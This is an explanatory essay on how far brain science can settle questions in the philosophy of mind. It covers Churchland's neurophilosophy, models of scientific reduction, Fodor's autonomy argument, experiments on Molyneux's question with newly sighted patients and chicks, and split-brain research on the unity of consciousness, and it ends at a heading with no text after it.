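# Can neuroscience resolve philosophical questions about the mind?

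## What it would mean for brain science to settle a philosophical question

Neurophilosophy uses brain science to make progress on traditional philosophical questions about the mind, such as what knowledge is, whether people choose freely and how experience relates to the brain. The Canadian philosopher Patricia Churchland named the programme with her book *Neurophilosophy* (1986). The philosophy of neuroscience, by contrast, studies the brain sciences themselves. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, a philosopher of neuroscience might study what researchers mean by representation in the brain, while a neurophilosopher might ask what neurological syndromes imply for the idea of a unified self.

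By the 1980s most scientists and philosophers no longer believed in a soul separate from the body. They were physicalists, who held that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. But physicalism does not settle the main dispute, which is whether studying brains will explain thinking. A person can believe that every thought is a brain event and still doubt that it will, just as a person can believe that every purchase is a physical event and not expect physics to help explain inflation.

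### Churchland's complaint against the armchair

Churchland began studying the brain partly because her own discipline, philosophy, irritated her. Churchland (2024), in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, remembers the Oxford of her student years as a "fountainhead of wordplay". She wanted to know how minds work, but the philosophers around her were analysing the meanings of words. Later, while teaching philosophy at the University of Manitoba, she tried to learn from a book the anatomy of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain through which every sense except smell reaches the cortex. She could not work out its three-dimensional shape from the printed slices and threw the book at the wall. The head of neuroanatomy at the medical school then let her attend first-year lectures and gave her a human brain to dissect. Clinicians invited her to their weekly case meetings, where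 she met a dairy farmer who, after a stroke, could no longer recognise faces, including his wife's, his cows' and his own in a mirror.

It is hard to see how anyone could have worked out from the concept of recognition that a person might lose the ability to recognize faces and little else. Churchland takes roughly this view in her 1986 book, which places its philosophical argument between a five-chapter introduction to neuroscience and a long chapter on theories of brain function. She called her method co-evolution, meaning that theories of the mind and theories of the brain develop together and correct one another, with no border between them fixed in advance. She writes that established philosophers mostly "loathed or ignored the book". Many scientists, including Francis Crick, liked it.

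Churchland (2022) restates her case in *What is Neurophilosophy and How Did Neurophilosophy Get Started?*, published in the *Journal of NeuroPhilosophy*. She argues that analysing a concept can reveal what people believe about a thing but not whether the thing exists. On her view, what people can or cannot conceive is a fact about their imaginations. Physicists once had a clear concept of caloric, a weightless fluid that supposedly flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, but no such fluid exists. In the nineteenth century "indivisible" was arguably part of the meaning of "atom", but atoms turned out to have parts. Immanuel Kant thought he had shown that space must be Euclidean, but it is not.

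These examples show that conceptual analysis is a poor way to find out what exists. It is still needed, because a physicist has to know what caloric was supposed to be before finding that it doesn't exist, and Churchland accepts that clarifying a concept can prevent confusion. She holds that knowing about the brain is necessary for understanding the mind, and complains that some critics took her to mean it was also sufficient.

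### Temperature, phlogiston and the cases in between

To work out what it would mean for neuroscience to settle a question about the mind, philosophers have usually looked at past cases in which one theory came to explain what another had explained. The more favorable outcome for the earlier theory is reduction, in which a more basic theory fully accounts for what the earlier one describes. Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of reduction in 1961. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* explains that, for Nagel, one theory reduces to another when its laws follow logically from the laws of the more basic theory. If the two theories use different terms, the derivation also needs statements connecting those terms, which later writers call bridge laws.

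The standard example is the temperature of a gas. The ideal gas law is *pV* = *NkT*, where *p* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *N* the number of molecules, *T* the absolute temperature and *k* the Boltzmann constant, which converts between temperature and energy. This law treats temperature as a basic quantity. Now suppose that a gas is only a collection of molecules, each of mass *m*, moving at an average speed *v* and obeying Newton's laws. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler (2025) goes through the textbook derivation of the pressure these molecules would exert.

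At any moment about one molecule in six is heading for a given wall, because there are three axes and two directions along each. During a short time *t*, the molecules that hit a patch of wall of area *A* are the ones heading for it from within a distance *vt*. That makes ⅙(*N*/*V*)*Avt* hits. Each molecule bounces straight back, so its momentum changes by 2*mv*. Multiplying the hits by the momentum and dividing by the time and the area gives the pressure, *p* = ⅓(*N*/*V*)*mv*², which one can rearrange as:

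*pV* = ⅔*N* × ½*mv*²

This equation does not include temperature, but it matches the gas law exactly if the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½*mv*², equals three halves of *kT*. This equality is the bridge law, and with it the gas law follows from mechanics.

*Kelvin*, a page by the American standards institute NIST, gives the same formula for the average energy that simple particles, such as single atoms, have from moving about. The formula multiplies 1.5 by the Boltzmann constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and the temperature. In a warm room at 300 K (27 °C), the result is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A helium atom with that much energy travels at roughly 1,370 metres per second, and a nitrogen molecule, which is seven times as heavy, travels at about 520. The two gases are equally warm because their molecules have the same average energy from moving about, even though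 their speeds differ.

A match between equations does not by itself establish an identity. *Intertheoretic Reduction* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) describes how physicists concluded that temperature in a gas is mean molecular kinetic energy, after this energy turned out to have all the causal properties that the older theory had given to temperature. People infer such an identity, rather than observe it, because it explains the data better than any available alternative.

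Kistler thinks that even this case needs more than mechanics. A single atom has no temperature, and the average energy of the molecules corresponds to a stable property of the gas only in equilibrium, when the overall spread of molecular speeds stays about the same while individual molecules speed up and slow down. The statistical ideas behind that condition do not follow from Newton's laws. Kistler uses this point against a model of reduction that Paul Churchland and others proposed as an improvement on Nagel's. Their model builds a close copy of the old theory inside the new one and needs no bridge laws. Kistler is himself a reductionist of a kind, so he is not objecting to reduction itself. But if gas physics needs connecting assumptions, it would be surprising if psychology did not.

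The identity also holds only for gases. In a solid, as the Churchlands point out, the energy of each vibrating particle keeps switching between kinetic and potential. A hot plasma contains no molecules at all, and the temperature of a vacuum consists in the distribution of wavelengths in the radiation crossing it. All of these count as temperature because they interact and obey the same laws of equilibrium. Nobody concludes from this variety that physics cannot explain heat, and the Churchlands see no reason to treat the mind differently if human vision, octopus vision and the vision of a future android have different physical bases.

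Chemists, by contrast, gave up phlogiston. Before Antoine Lavoisier, they held that a burning body gives off this substance and leaves ash behind. Lavoisier showed that a burning body instead takes up oxygen, and nothing in his chemistry played phlogiston's role. Giving up a category because a better theory has nothing that corresponds to it is called elimination. Chemists still accepted that things burn, and dropped only the substance they had posited to explain burning.

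In developing the science of heat, physicists kept the concept of temperature but threw out caloric. Neuroscience might likewise preserve some parts of the everyday picture of mental life, such as memory, and not others. The Churchlands suggest beliefs and the will as candidates for elimination.

Partial revision lies between the two ends. At speeds far below that of light, no experiment can distinguish the predictions of Einstein's special relativity from Newton's. But in Einstein's theory a body has a mass only relative to a frame of reference, whereas Newton treated mass as a property of the body itself. Newton's laws therefore survive as good approximations, though the picture of the world behind them does not. Attempts at reduction can also fail. For about forty years physicists expected to explain electromagnetism by the mechanics of an aether that filled all space. Relativity led them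 to abandon the aether and accept electromagnetism as a fundamental theory.

### Correlation, intervention and mechanism

Nagel's account suits physics, where there are laws to derive. Neuroscience has few theories of that form, and several critics have faulted the account for leaving such sciences out. Much of the explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, which means it shows what each part does and how the parts together produce a capacity. The philosopher Carl Craver, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that such explanations appeal to "the organized activities and interactions" of a mechanism's components, and he denies that this is reduction. Others think mechanistic explanation and reduction are compatible, and Nagel's own example of explaining a headache by its detailed physiological conditions looks much like a mechanistic explanation.

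Research on walking in cats shows how much an explanation of this kind requires. In Larry Jordan's laboratory at Manitoba, where Churchland worked, researchers removed a cat's cerebrum under anaesthesia, held the animal upright in a sling and let its paws touch a treadmill, and the cat walked. Suppose someone now finds neurons in its spinal cord that fire in time with the steps. This correlation is ambiguous, because the neurons may be driving the legs, or the moving legs may be sending signals back to the neurons. An intervention is more informative. Churchland reports that altering the chemical balance in the cord made the cat walk faster or slower, so the state of the cord affects the walking. To explain how the rhythm arises, the group also needed to know the circuit, meaning which neurons excite or inhibit which others, and how this arrangement produces a rhythm that perhaps no neuron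 in it produces alone.

Most of the evidence philosophers take from human neuroscience comes from six methods. Four record brain activity, and the other two depend on a change to the brain.

- With electroencephalography (EEG), researchers measure voltages on the scalp, which show to within thousandths of a second when large groups of neurons are active but only roughly where.
- With magnetoencephalography (MEG), they measure the faint magnetic fields that the same currents produce, with equally fine timing and often a better idea of the location.
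- With functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), they follow changes in blood oxygen, which locate activity to within a few millimetres but lag behind it by seconds.
- Electrodes inside the skull, which surgeons usually place to treat epilepsy, record precisely in both space and time, though only from the sites that the patient's treatment requires.
- In lesion studies, researchers ask what people can no longer do after a stroke, an injury or an operation has destroyed a known part of the brain.
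- In stimulation studies, they pass a small current through electrodes, or send a magnetic pulse through the skull, and observe what the person does or reports.

Lesions and stimulation come closer to showing causes, but damage to one area may disturb others connected to it, and a single patient may be unusual. Hanna and Antonio Damasio therefore collected as many cases as they could at the University of Iowa to test whether lesions in similar areas have similar effects.

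### Fodor's case for leaving the brain out

The best-known argument that none of this will do much for psychology comes from Fodor (1974), a physicalist. *Special Sciences* starts from Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. Every payment is a physical event, but people pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques, and a physical description that covered every possible payment would be an endless list of unrelated items. No law of physics is about such a list. So if Gresham's law is true, economists can state a true generalisation that can't be stated in the categories of physics.

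Jerry Fodor thought psychology probably stands in the same relation to neurology. Each particular thought is a brain event, but the kinds of state that psychologists need, such as remembering or wanting, may not match any kinds that neurologists recognise. Psychology would then be autonomous, with its own laws that nobody could derive from laws about neurons. He argued for this in 1974 on the grounds that researchers had found only the roughest correspondences between types of mental state and types of neural state, and that different kinds of physical state might produce the same kind of mental state, a thesis philosophers call multiple realisability. Even computers, which have no neurons, might share a psychology with people.

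Churchland replies that the autonomy thesis was "just a prediction" about where science would go, and that its supporters backed it with speculation. She says progress on decision-making, attention and the brain's representation of space has since undercut it. She also rejects the comparison that made the thesis attractive, in which thinking is software and the brain is the hardware that happens to run it. One can understand PowerPoint without knowing anything about chips, but brains store and process information in the same structures and change those structures as they learn, so the division between software and hardware fits them badly.

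Fodor half concedes that his doubt about reduction is only a prediction. He writes that whether reductionism asks too much is "finally an empirical question", and he does not claim to have a knock-down argument, so his paper does not justify ignoring the brain. Still, the progress Churchland cites is largely the discovery of mechanisms, which Fodor expected. He says the point of reduction is to explain how physical processes make events conform to the laws of sciences like psychology, and he looks to physiology to explain exceptions to those laws. But he doubted that psychological categories would correspond to neural ones. Refuting him would require evidence that the same type of neural process is at work whenever creatures remember, or whenever they attend to something.

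Some evidence of that sort comes from research on animals. Kistler notes that researchers study vision in macaques and cats, and learning by conditioning in a sea slug, and that the success of this work supports the assumption that humans share many of the mechanisms. This evidence does not cover the beliefs and desires Fodor cared most about. Fodor kept his view, and returned to the subject in *Special sciences* (1997), subtitled "Still autonomous after all these years".

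### What a finding can and cannot settle

Some disputes about the mind persist because people confuse empirical, conceptual and normative questions. An experiment by the psychologist Gordon Gallup, which Churchland cites, helps to separate them. Experimenters put a red mark above the eyebrows of anaesthetised chimpanzees. When the animals later saw themselves in a mirror, they studied the mark, touched it and then inspected the finger. Whether chimpanzees do this is an empirical question, which observation answers. Whether doing it amounts to being self-conscious is a conceptual question, because the answer depends on what counts as self-consciousness. Whether people may keep such an animal in a cage is a normative question, because it concerns what people ought to do.

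Churchland accepts the last distinction. She lists doctor-assisted suicide as a political problem and the choice of a new job as a personal one. She is much more suspicious of conceptual questions. When Daniel Dennett argued in 1979 that what we typically mean by consciousness requires verbal skills, she objected that he had confused consciousness with one test for it, the ability to report it. Her objection draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's idea that what a word means reflects what people believe about the world, so meanings shift as knowledge grows.

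She is right that concepts change under pressure from evidence, but evidence alone does not determine whether a concept should change. When physicists found that atoms have parts, they could have said that the things they had been calling atoms were not atoms. Instead, they kept the word and dropped "indivisible" from its meaning, for the good reason that this way of speaking would serve physics best. A finding about the brain leaves a similar choice open, and someone has to argue for one of the options.

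A linking premise is a claim that connects a finding to a philosophical conclusion but is not itself established by the finding. For example, a stroke took away a dairy farmer in Manitoba's ability to recognise faces and left his other abilities intact. One might conclude that recognising faces takes more than seeing well and having a good memory. This conclusion assumes that if damage can remove one ability and spare another, the two depend on at least partly different processes in the brain. Few people would reject that assumption, so the argument seems to need no linking premise.

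Other conclusions depend far more on their linking premises. The neuroscientist Josef Parvizi and his colleagues electrically stimulated a small part of the cingulate gyrus, in the middle of the brain, in a patient they were preparing for surgery. The patient described a determination to gather courage and face some difficulty. The feeling stopped and restarted with the current, and stimulating the same region in another patient had a very similar effect. Churchland concludes that the current caused the feeling, and she counts the result among her reasons for thinking that conscious states are brain states. A dualist, who believes that experience is something over and above the physical, can accept every detail of the experiment and say that brain states cause experiences without being identical to them. Churchland admits that this is consistent, but replies that one could equally insist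 that temperature is an occult property that merely accompanies molecular motion, and nobody would take that seriously. Her linking premise is that we should identify two things when doing so explains the evidence better than any rival. Her opponents reply that experience is a special case, because explaining what the brain does would not explain why there is any experience at all, which philosophers call the hard problem.

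The neurologist Wagner-Altendorf (2023), in *Philosophy and neuroscience on consciousness*, goes further and says it is difficult to find any philosophical position that empirical data rule out. He notes that the theory that consciousness is the broadcasting of information across the brain is compatible with both reductive physicalism and a dualism in which experience has no effects. This is fair as a point about logic, though by the same standard no experiment has ever ruled out the view that temperature is an occult property. It is less convincing about philosophical positions that make claims about what happens in the body. Descartes believed that a non-physical soul moves the body. Churchland argues that such a soul would have to violate the conservation of energy, and no one has ever measured such a violation. A dualist can avoid this objection by holding that the soul moves nothing,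 but that means giving up Descartes's position.

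## Molyneux's question: would a newly sighted person recognise shapes known by touch?

Philosophical positions are easiest to test when they predict what somebody will do. In 1688 William Molyneux, a Dublin politician whose wife was blind, wrote to the English philosopher John Locke with a question that calls for such a prediction. A man blind from birth has learned by touch to tell a metal cube from a metal sphere of about the same size. If he gains his sight and sees the two objects on a table, can he tell which is the cube before touching them? Locke did not answer at first, but when Molyneux asked again, he replied that the problem would "deserve to be published to the world", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Problem*. Locke printed it in the 1694 edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*.

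The question bears on whether sight and touch share ideas of shape. The philosopher Schwenkler, in *Do things look the way they feel?*, explains the issue with two comparisons. Most people can recognise a banana by its look and by its taste, but only because they have learned that the two go together. By contrast, anyone who can tell which of two tones came first can also tell whether a tone came before a flash, apparently without having to learn how order in hearing relates to order in sight. If shape is like order in time, the man should recognise the cube, but if it is like the taste of bananas, he will have to learn how the cube's look goes with its feel.

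### What Locke, Berkeley and Leibniz predicted

Molyneux answered no, because the man had not yet learned how the things he felt would look. Locke agreed because he thought that a sphere at first gives the eye only a flat circle of various colours, and that people learn through practice to judge it to be a ball of a single colour. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molyneux's Question*, some readers have inferred that Locke would have expected the man to recognise a flat circle.

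In 1709, George Berkeley held that the ideas of sight and touch have nothing in common, so that "we never see and feel one and the same object". Spence and Di Stefano (2024) point out in *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* that if someone asked a newly sighted man which of two objects he saw was the sphere he used to feel, Berkeley would have to say that the correct answer was neither.

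Gottfried Leibniz said yes, provided that the man was told the two things in front of him were the cube and the sphere, and had time to get over the strangeness of seeing. He could then work out which was which by geometry. A cube seen face on has four axes of symmetry and a sphere has infinitely many, and a person can discover this by touch or by sight. A test fair to all three philosophers would therefore need flat shapes as well as solid ones, and would give the man time to think.

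For a long time the evidence came from surgeons. In 1728 William Cheselden reported that a boy whose cataracts he had removed could not recognise by sight the objects he knew by touch, and Berkeley took this as confirmation of his own view. But nobody had established how well the boy could see, and patients may still be unable to make out shapes after an operation lets light back into their eyes.

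### Five patients in India

A better test needs people who were born blind, can be cured by surgery, and are old enough to follow instructions. They are rare in rich countries, where doctors usually treat curable blindness in infancy, but many blind children in poorer countries never get treatment. Project Prakash, led by Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds such children in India, arranges their surgery and studies how they learn to see. Five of its patients took part in an experiment that Richard Held, Sinha and their colleagues published in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2011.

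Four of the patients were boys, aged 8, 12, 14 and 17, born with dense cataracts in both eyes. The fifth was a 16-year-old girl with clouded corneas. Before treatment they could all tell light from dark, and two could locate a bright light, but none could make out shapes. Surgeons replaced the boys' lenses with artificial ones and gave the girl a corneal transplant. The researchers tested all five within 48 hours of the operation on the first eye.

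The test used 20 pairs of solid shapes made from children's building blocks. To minimise the effect of blurred vision, the shapes were roughly 3 to 11 centimetres across and stood on a white background about 30 centimetres away. In each trial the patient examined one object, was then given both objects in the pair, and had to say which was the original.

When the patients felt an object and then had to pick it out from two by touch, they were right 98% of the time, so they understood the task. When they did everything by sight, they were right 92% of the time, so they could see some difference between the objects. But when they felt the object and had to pick it out by sight, they averaged 58%, and no individual patient did reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing.

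Three of the patients later retook the touch-to-sight test with new objects and now averaged about 80%. They had had no training in between, only everyday experience of seeing. One was retested after five days, another after a week and the third after four and a half months, although accounts of the experiment often say that the improvement took five days. The link between touch and sight can evidently form within days, but two people are too few to show how long it usually takes.

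Held and his colleagues concluded that the answer to Molyneux's question is "likely negative". They suspected that the patients had improved by learning to match simple features, such as corners and curved edges, which people can both see and feel. Leibniz could have accepted the first result, since he wanted the man to get used to seeing before anyone tested him.

### Did the patients see the shapes?

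Failing to match a seen shape with a felt one is evidence against ideas shared by sight and touch only if the patients saw the shape. Schwenkler (2012), in *On the matching of seen and felt shape by newly sighted subjects*, doubts that they did. In the sight-to-sight test, the objects stood still and the patient stayed in the same chair, so the matching object looked much as it had the first time. A patient could have picked it out by colour, shadow or rough outline without seeing its shape clearly. Colour and shadow would not have helped a patient match a seen object to one they had only felt.

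Work with sighted adults supports this distinction. Lacey and colleagues had people study block shapes by sight or by touch and then recognise them, sometimes with the shape rotated 180 degrees. The rotation made recognition worse within one sense but not across the two. Matching across the senses therefore seems to rely on a grasp of the whole shape that doesn't depend on the angle of view. Newly sighted people may lack this. Yuri Ostrovsky and others at Project Prakash showed three patients shaded pictures of cubes and pyramids between two weeks and three months after surgery. The patients reported several objects in each picture, one for each face.

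Schwenkler proposes repeating the experiment with the objects on a rotating platform, or with patients who can move around them, after checking that the patients can recognise an object from a new angle. Movement seems to help. One man, who lost his sight at three and regained it forty years later, described a drawing of a cube as "a square with lines", but saw a cube at once when the experimenters simulated its motion in depth. If moving objects don't help enough, Schwenkler would use simpler ones, such as Molyneux's original cube and sphere, or flat figures.

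McKyton and colleagues found that eleven people with restored sight could pick out the odd one among several items by its flat shape, but could only guess when the difference was in three dimensions. The philosopher Kevin Connolly therefore recommended testing with raised-line drawings, which people could learn by touch before surgery. Cheng (2015), in *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically*, replies that such drawings make the task easier for sight but harder for touch. Many blind children make mistakes even with raised circles and squares, and it is not obvious to them that a shape's outline has to be unbroken. Cheng thinks that enough training before surgery could solve this, but that the experiment is harder than its advocates suppose.

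Schwenkler's criticism of the experiment is sound, but he also concludes that the patients failed only because they could not see the shapes. The second round of tests makes that harder to believe. If newly sighted people cannot see a cube as a single solid for weeks or months, then the two patients who improved within a week presumably still couldn't, yet they could match seen shapes to felt ones. They may have learned to pick out corners and edges more steadily, or they may have learned which seen corners go with which felt ones. Only the second is the kind of learning Molyneux had in mind, and the results fit both explanations.

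Nobody seems to have run the version with turning objects. The nearest thing to a new result is a study from Ethiopia by Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*. They tested two boys, aged 11 and 13, who had reportedly had cataracts in both eyes since birth. Four or five days after surgery, each boy felt a simple wooden block inside a bag and pointed to whichever of two shapes matched it. Each got nine out of ten right, with real blocks and with flat pictures on a screen, although neither could perceive depth by using both eyes together.

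This suggests that the answer is yes, but four or five days may have been long enough to learn. It is also unclear how blind the boys had been. Five days after the operation, one of them had normal acuity in one eye, whereas the best of Held's patients could resolve only detail about fourteen times coarser. That boy may have had more useful vision as a small child than his medical history suggests.

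### Chicks raised in the dark

Versace, Freeland and Emmerson (2024), in *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem*, avoided the problem of damaged vision by using chicks, which hatch with working eyes and are not harmed by a day in darkness. The chicks hatched in the dark in boxes containing two wooden cubes, which were smooth for some chicks and had metal bolts sticking out of the sides for others. Young chicks become attached to whatever they are exposed to, a process called imprinting. Infrared recordings of other chicks in the same conditions showed them touching the cubes for more than half the time.

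After at least 24 hours, each chick was placed in a lit arena, where it could see for the first time. A smooth cube and a bumpy cube rotated slowly behind mesh in separate corners. Of 103 chicks, 72 approached either cube. Of the time they spent near the cubes, chicks raised with smooth cubes spent 61% by the smooth one, compared with 45% for those raised with bumpy cubes. The groups already differed in the first minute. The effect is modest, and the chicks raised with bumpy cubes showed little preference. Still, the groups differed only in what they had felt in the dark, so touch must have influenced their response to what they saw, without any experience of the two senses together.

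The paper's title claims too much. Both objects were cubes, so the chicks had to tell bumpy from smooth rather than a cube from a sphere. They also showed a preference, which does not require identifying anything.

The chick results are good evidence against the claim that no creature can transfer anything from touch to sight until experience has paired the two senses. The results from the chicks and the patients would contradict each other only if both tested this claim. The chick results help much less to explain why five people failed with complicated shapes after 8 to 17 years without useful vision.

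Human newborns are a closer comparison. Arlette Streri let newborns hold a shape they could not see. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they then looked longer at a different shape, as if the one they had held was already familiar. In an earlier experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, infants who had sucked a smooth or a bumpy pacifier looked more at the kind they had sucked. Other researchers have had trouble repeating that result, and Spence and Di Stefano find little convincing evidence that babies match shapes across the senses from birth.

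### Several questions in place of one

*Many Molyneux Questions* generalises the problem to whether someone who can recognise a feature with one sense can, through that ability alone, recognise it with another. There is no reason to expect the same answer for texture, flat shapes and solid shapes. In his first letter, Molyneux also asked whether the man could tell by sight if the objects were within his reach.

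The provisional answer to the version about solid shapes at first sight is that people who have just gained their sight can't reliably pick out by eye a complicated object they have felt, though at least some can soon afterwards. Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, found that people who gained sight late also quickly learned after surgery to combine what they saw with what they felt, and that some did it as well as possible within years.

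But early blindness can have lasting effects. Sighted people who cross their hands sometimes assign a touch to the wrong hand, because they automatically locate touches in the space they see. People blind from birth don't make this mistake. In *A Sensitive Period for Automaticity Rather than Ability*, Badde, Sourav and colleagues (2026) studied people who had been temporarily blind from cataracts, and concluded that locating touches this way becomes automatic only in those who could see early in life.

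Whether sight and touch share ideas of shape remains open, and a cleaner experiment alone would not settle the question. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* points out that newly sighted patients who succeeded at first glance might have reasoned their way to the answer, for example by noticing by touch that an object had many studs and then choosing the busier patch in view. Janet Levin has suggested making this harder by using shapes that are more alike, such as a square and a near-square with bulging sides. Even then, inborn wiring might make the sight of a square call up the feel of one, although the two ideas had nothing in common. Success would be evidence for shared ideas only with the linking premise that the patients used neither of these routes.

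Evidence from people born blind gives Leibniz some support. Sighted people find squares and rectangles easier to process than four-sided figures without parallel sides, symmetry or right angles. In *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity Emerges Independently of Vision*, Adriano, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2025) gave congenitally blind adults a tactile version of a task used with sighted people, and found that they too are sensitive to this regularity. The two groups therefore appear to organise shapes in a similar way, as one would expect if geometry were not specific to sight or touch. This does not show that a blind person who gained sight would recognise a square on seeing one.

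In all of these experiments the evidence was behaviour, such as which block a patient chose or which cube a chick approached. Brain recordings can help show whether newly sighted patients are a good guide to everyone else. Sourav and colleagues used EEG to study people whose congenital cataracts surgeons had removed. They found that the visual cortex's first response was roughly normal but the next, from areas further along, was much weaker. *Visual and auditory object representations in ventral visual cortex after restoring sight* (Rączy, Linke and colleagues, 2025) reports brain imaging that showed normal selectivity for scenes in such people but much weaker selectivity for faces. If sight and touch come to share a representation of shape in the later stages of vision, these patients could fail Molyneux's test even though people who have always seen do have shared ideas of shape.

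## Split-brain patients and the unity of the mind

Molyneux assumed that the man who had felt the cube and now saw it would have a single mind in which to compare the two experiences. That is harder to assume about split-brain patients, whom neuroscientists have studied since the 1960s. When these patients hold an object in the left hand without looking at it, they often cannot name it or find its match with the right hand.

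Surgeons had cut the patients' corpus callosum, a sheet of 200 million or more nerve fibres that connects the left and right halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. They did this to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. In some patients they also cut smaller connecting bundles, but they left the deeper parts of the brain intact. The operation is now rare, because most patients can take drugs or have less drastic surgery instead.

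At first the operation seemed to do little. Researchers who examined 26 patients in Rochester, New York, in the 1940s found no clear change in how they thought or behaved. Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at the California Institute of Technology, wondered what a structure as large as the callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* describes how he began with cats and monkeys. He cut the callosum and the crossing point of the optic nerves, so that each eye sent signals to only one hemisphere. When his group trained an animal on a task with one eye covered and then moved the cover to the other eye, the animal had to learn the task again. In 1962 Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients.

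### What the patients said and what their hands did

The human experiments depend on how the body connects to the brain. The right hemisphere receives visual signals from everything to the left of the point where a person is looking, and the left hemisphere receives those from the right. The right hemisphere also receives most touch signals from the left hand and largely controls that hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech.

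The patient stares at the middle of a screen while the experimenter flashes a picture to one side. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* explains that the flash lasts a tenth of a second, too short for the patient to look towards it. If a spoon appears on the right, the patient says "spoon". If it appears on the left, the patient says that nothing was there. The experimenter then asks the patient to feel several hidden objects with the left hand, and the patient picks out a spoon but still cannot say what it is.

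*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by twelve researchers from both sides of the current dispute, describes a patient called Joe. When the word "Texas" appeared on the left, he drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, and his comments showed he had no idea why.

Patients often do explain their actions, and the explanation can be wrong. In the 1970s Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a teenager known as P.S. a chicken's claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, and asked him to choose related pictures from a set in front of him. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand and to a shovel with his left. The shovel went with the snow, but when they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that produces plausible explanations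 of a person's actions even when it has no information about their causes. He thinks everybody has one, and that it helps explain why the patients still feel like one person.

MacKay and MacKay had Joe play a guessing game with himself. They flashed a digit on the left. He guessed aloud, then pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower, until he reached the right answer. The exchange looks like a conversation between two people, but De Haan's group point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

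### One subject, two, or no definite number

Sperry and Gazzaniga concluded that the operation had left two minds in one head. Whether they were right depends partly on what makes something a single mind. *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, describes a driver who waits at a red light and hears a song while watching people cross the road. She can report both the song and the people and use both in her reasoning, which philosophers call access unity. There is also something it is like for her to see and hear them together, which they call phenomenal unity. Both experiences also belong to her, which is subject unity. The flashed pictures show that split-brain patients lack some access unity, since information that guides the left hand is unavailable for speech. Showing that they lack phenomenal or subject unity takes further argument.

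The best argument for two minds is that patients can do so much with pictures they deny seeing. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, including Gazzaniga, make this argument in *Unifying control over the body* (2018). Patients who cannot name a picture shown on the left can still match it to a word or a related idea, or remember it and compare it with a later one. Volz and colleagues find it hard to believe that anyone could do this without a separate stream of consciousness in the right hemisphere. Their argument assumes that such complex processing has to be conscious. De Haan's group reply that many unconscious processes run side by side even in a healthy brain. Still, if someone who had lost their speech in a stroke could do these things, few people would doubt that they were conscious.

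The case for one mind starts from the fact that, outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else and say they feel unchanged. Some have trouble at first. One woman, Vicki, would reach for something in the supermarket with her right hand and find her left hand interfering, but after about a year she could shop and dress normally. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* notes that even patients with an unruly hand regard it as an annoying limb and do not report a second personality. But patients give these reports in speech, which the left hemisphere controls, so a second subject who couldn't speak could not contradict them. One might expect such a subject to have protested somehow in all these years, though if it had the same body, habits and memories, it might have little reason to protest.

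Philosophers who think a split-brain patient has one mind also have to explain the experiments. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers suggested that the patient's experience might stay unified while access to it breaks down, so that the patient sees both pictures together but cannot combine them in thought or speech. Bayne later proposed that a single consciousness switches rapidly between the hemispheres. The switching theory has trouble explaining two experiments cited by Volz and colleagues. In one, patients remembered two different visual sequences at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains could not do. In the other, patients found a target about twice as fast when the experimenters spread the display across both sides, while people with intact brains were no faster. Bayne could answer that only one of the two processes is conscious at any moment, but he would then need an independent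 way of telling which.

A third view is that the patient's consciousness is only partly unified. Suppose an alarming picture on the left makes the patient afraid, and the fear spreads to both hemispheres through the deeper parts of the brain. The patient might then experience the fear together with that picture, and also together with a different picture on the right, but never experience the two pictures together. The philosophers Michael Lockwood and Elizabeth Schechter have explored this possibility. Such a mind is very hard to imagine from the inside, though that may only show the limits of imagination.

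In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (Nagel, 1971), Thomas Nagel argued that no whole number of minds fits the evidence. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, sets out the argument as a series of options that Nagel rejects:

- Perhaps only the left hemisphere supports a mind. But if it stopped working and the patient could still do what the right hemisphere makes possible, we would not deny that the patient was conscious.
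- Perhaps there are two minds. But the patient's behaviour is too well integrated in everyday life.
- Perhaps there is one poorly integrated mind. But it would have to attend to two separate tasks at once, and it is hard to see what being such a mind could be like.
- Perhaps there is one mind that splits during experiments. But flashing pictures changes nothing in the patient's anatomy.

Nagel concluded that there may be no answer to how many minds the patient has, and that the ordinary idea of a single person might one day seem quaint. Some summaries wrongly suggest that he thought the patient has one and a half minds. His objections to the various counts differ in strength. Two minds that shared a body and a past would have every reason to cooperate, so the patient's ordinary behaviour is only weak evidence against there being two. People fall asleep without any change in their anatomy,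 so a mind might also split without one. Still, his argument shows that each way of counting gives up something that people normally take for granted about minds.

### Two patients who could answer with either hand

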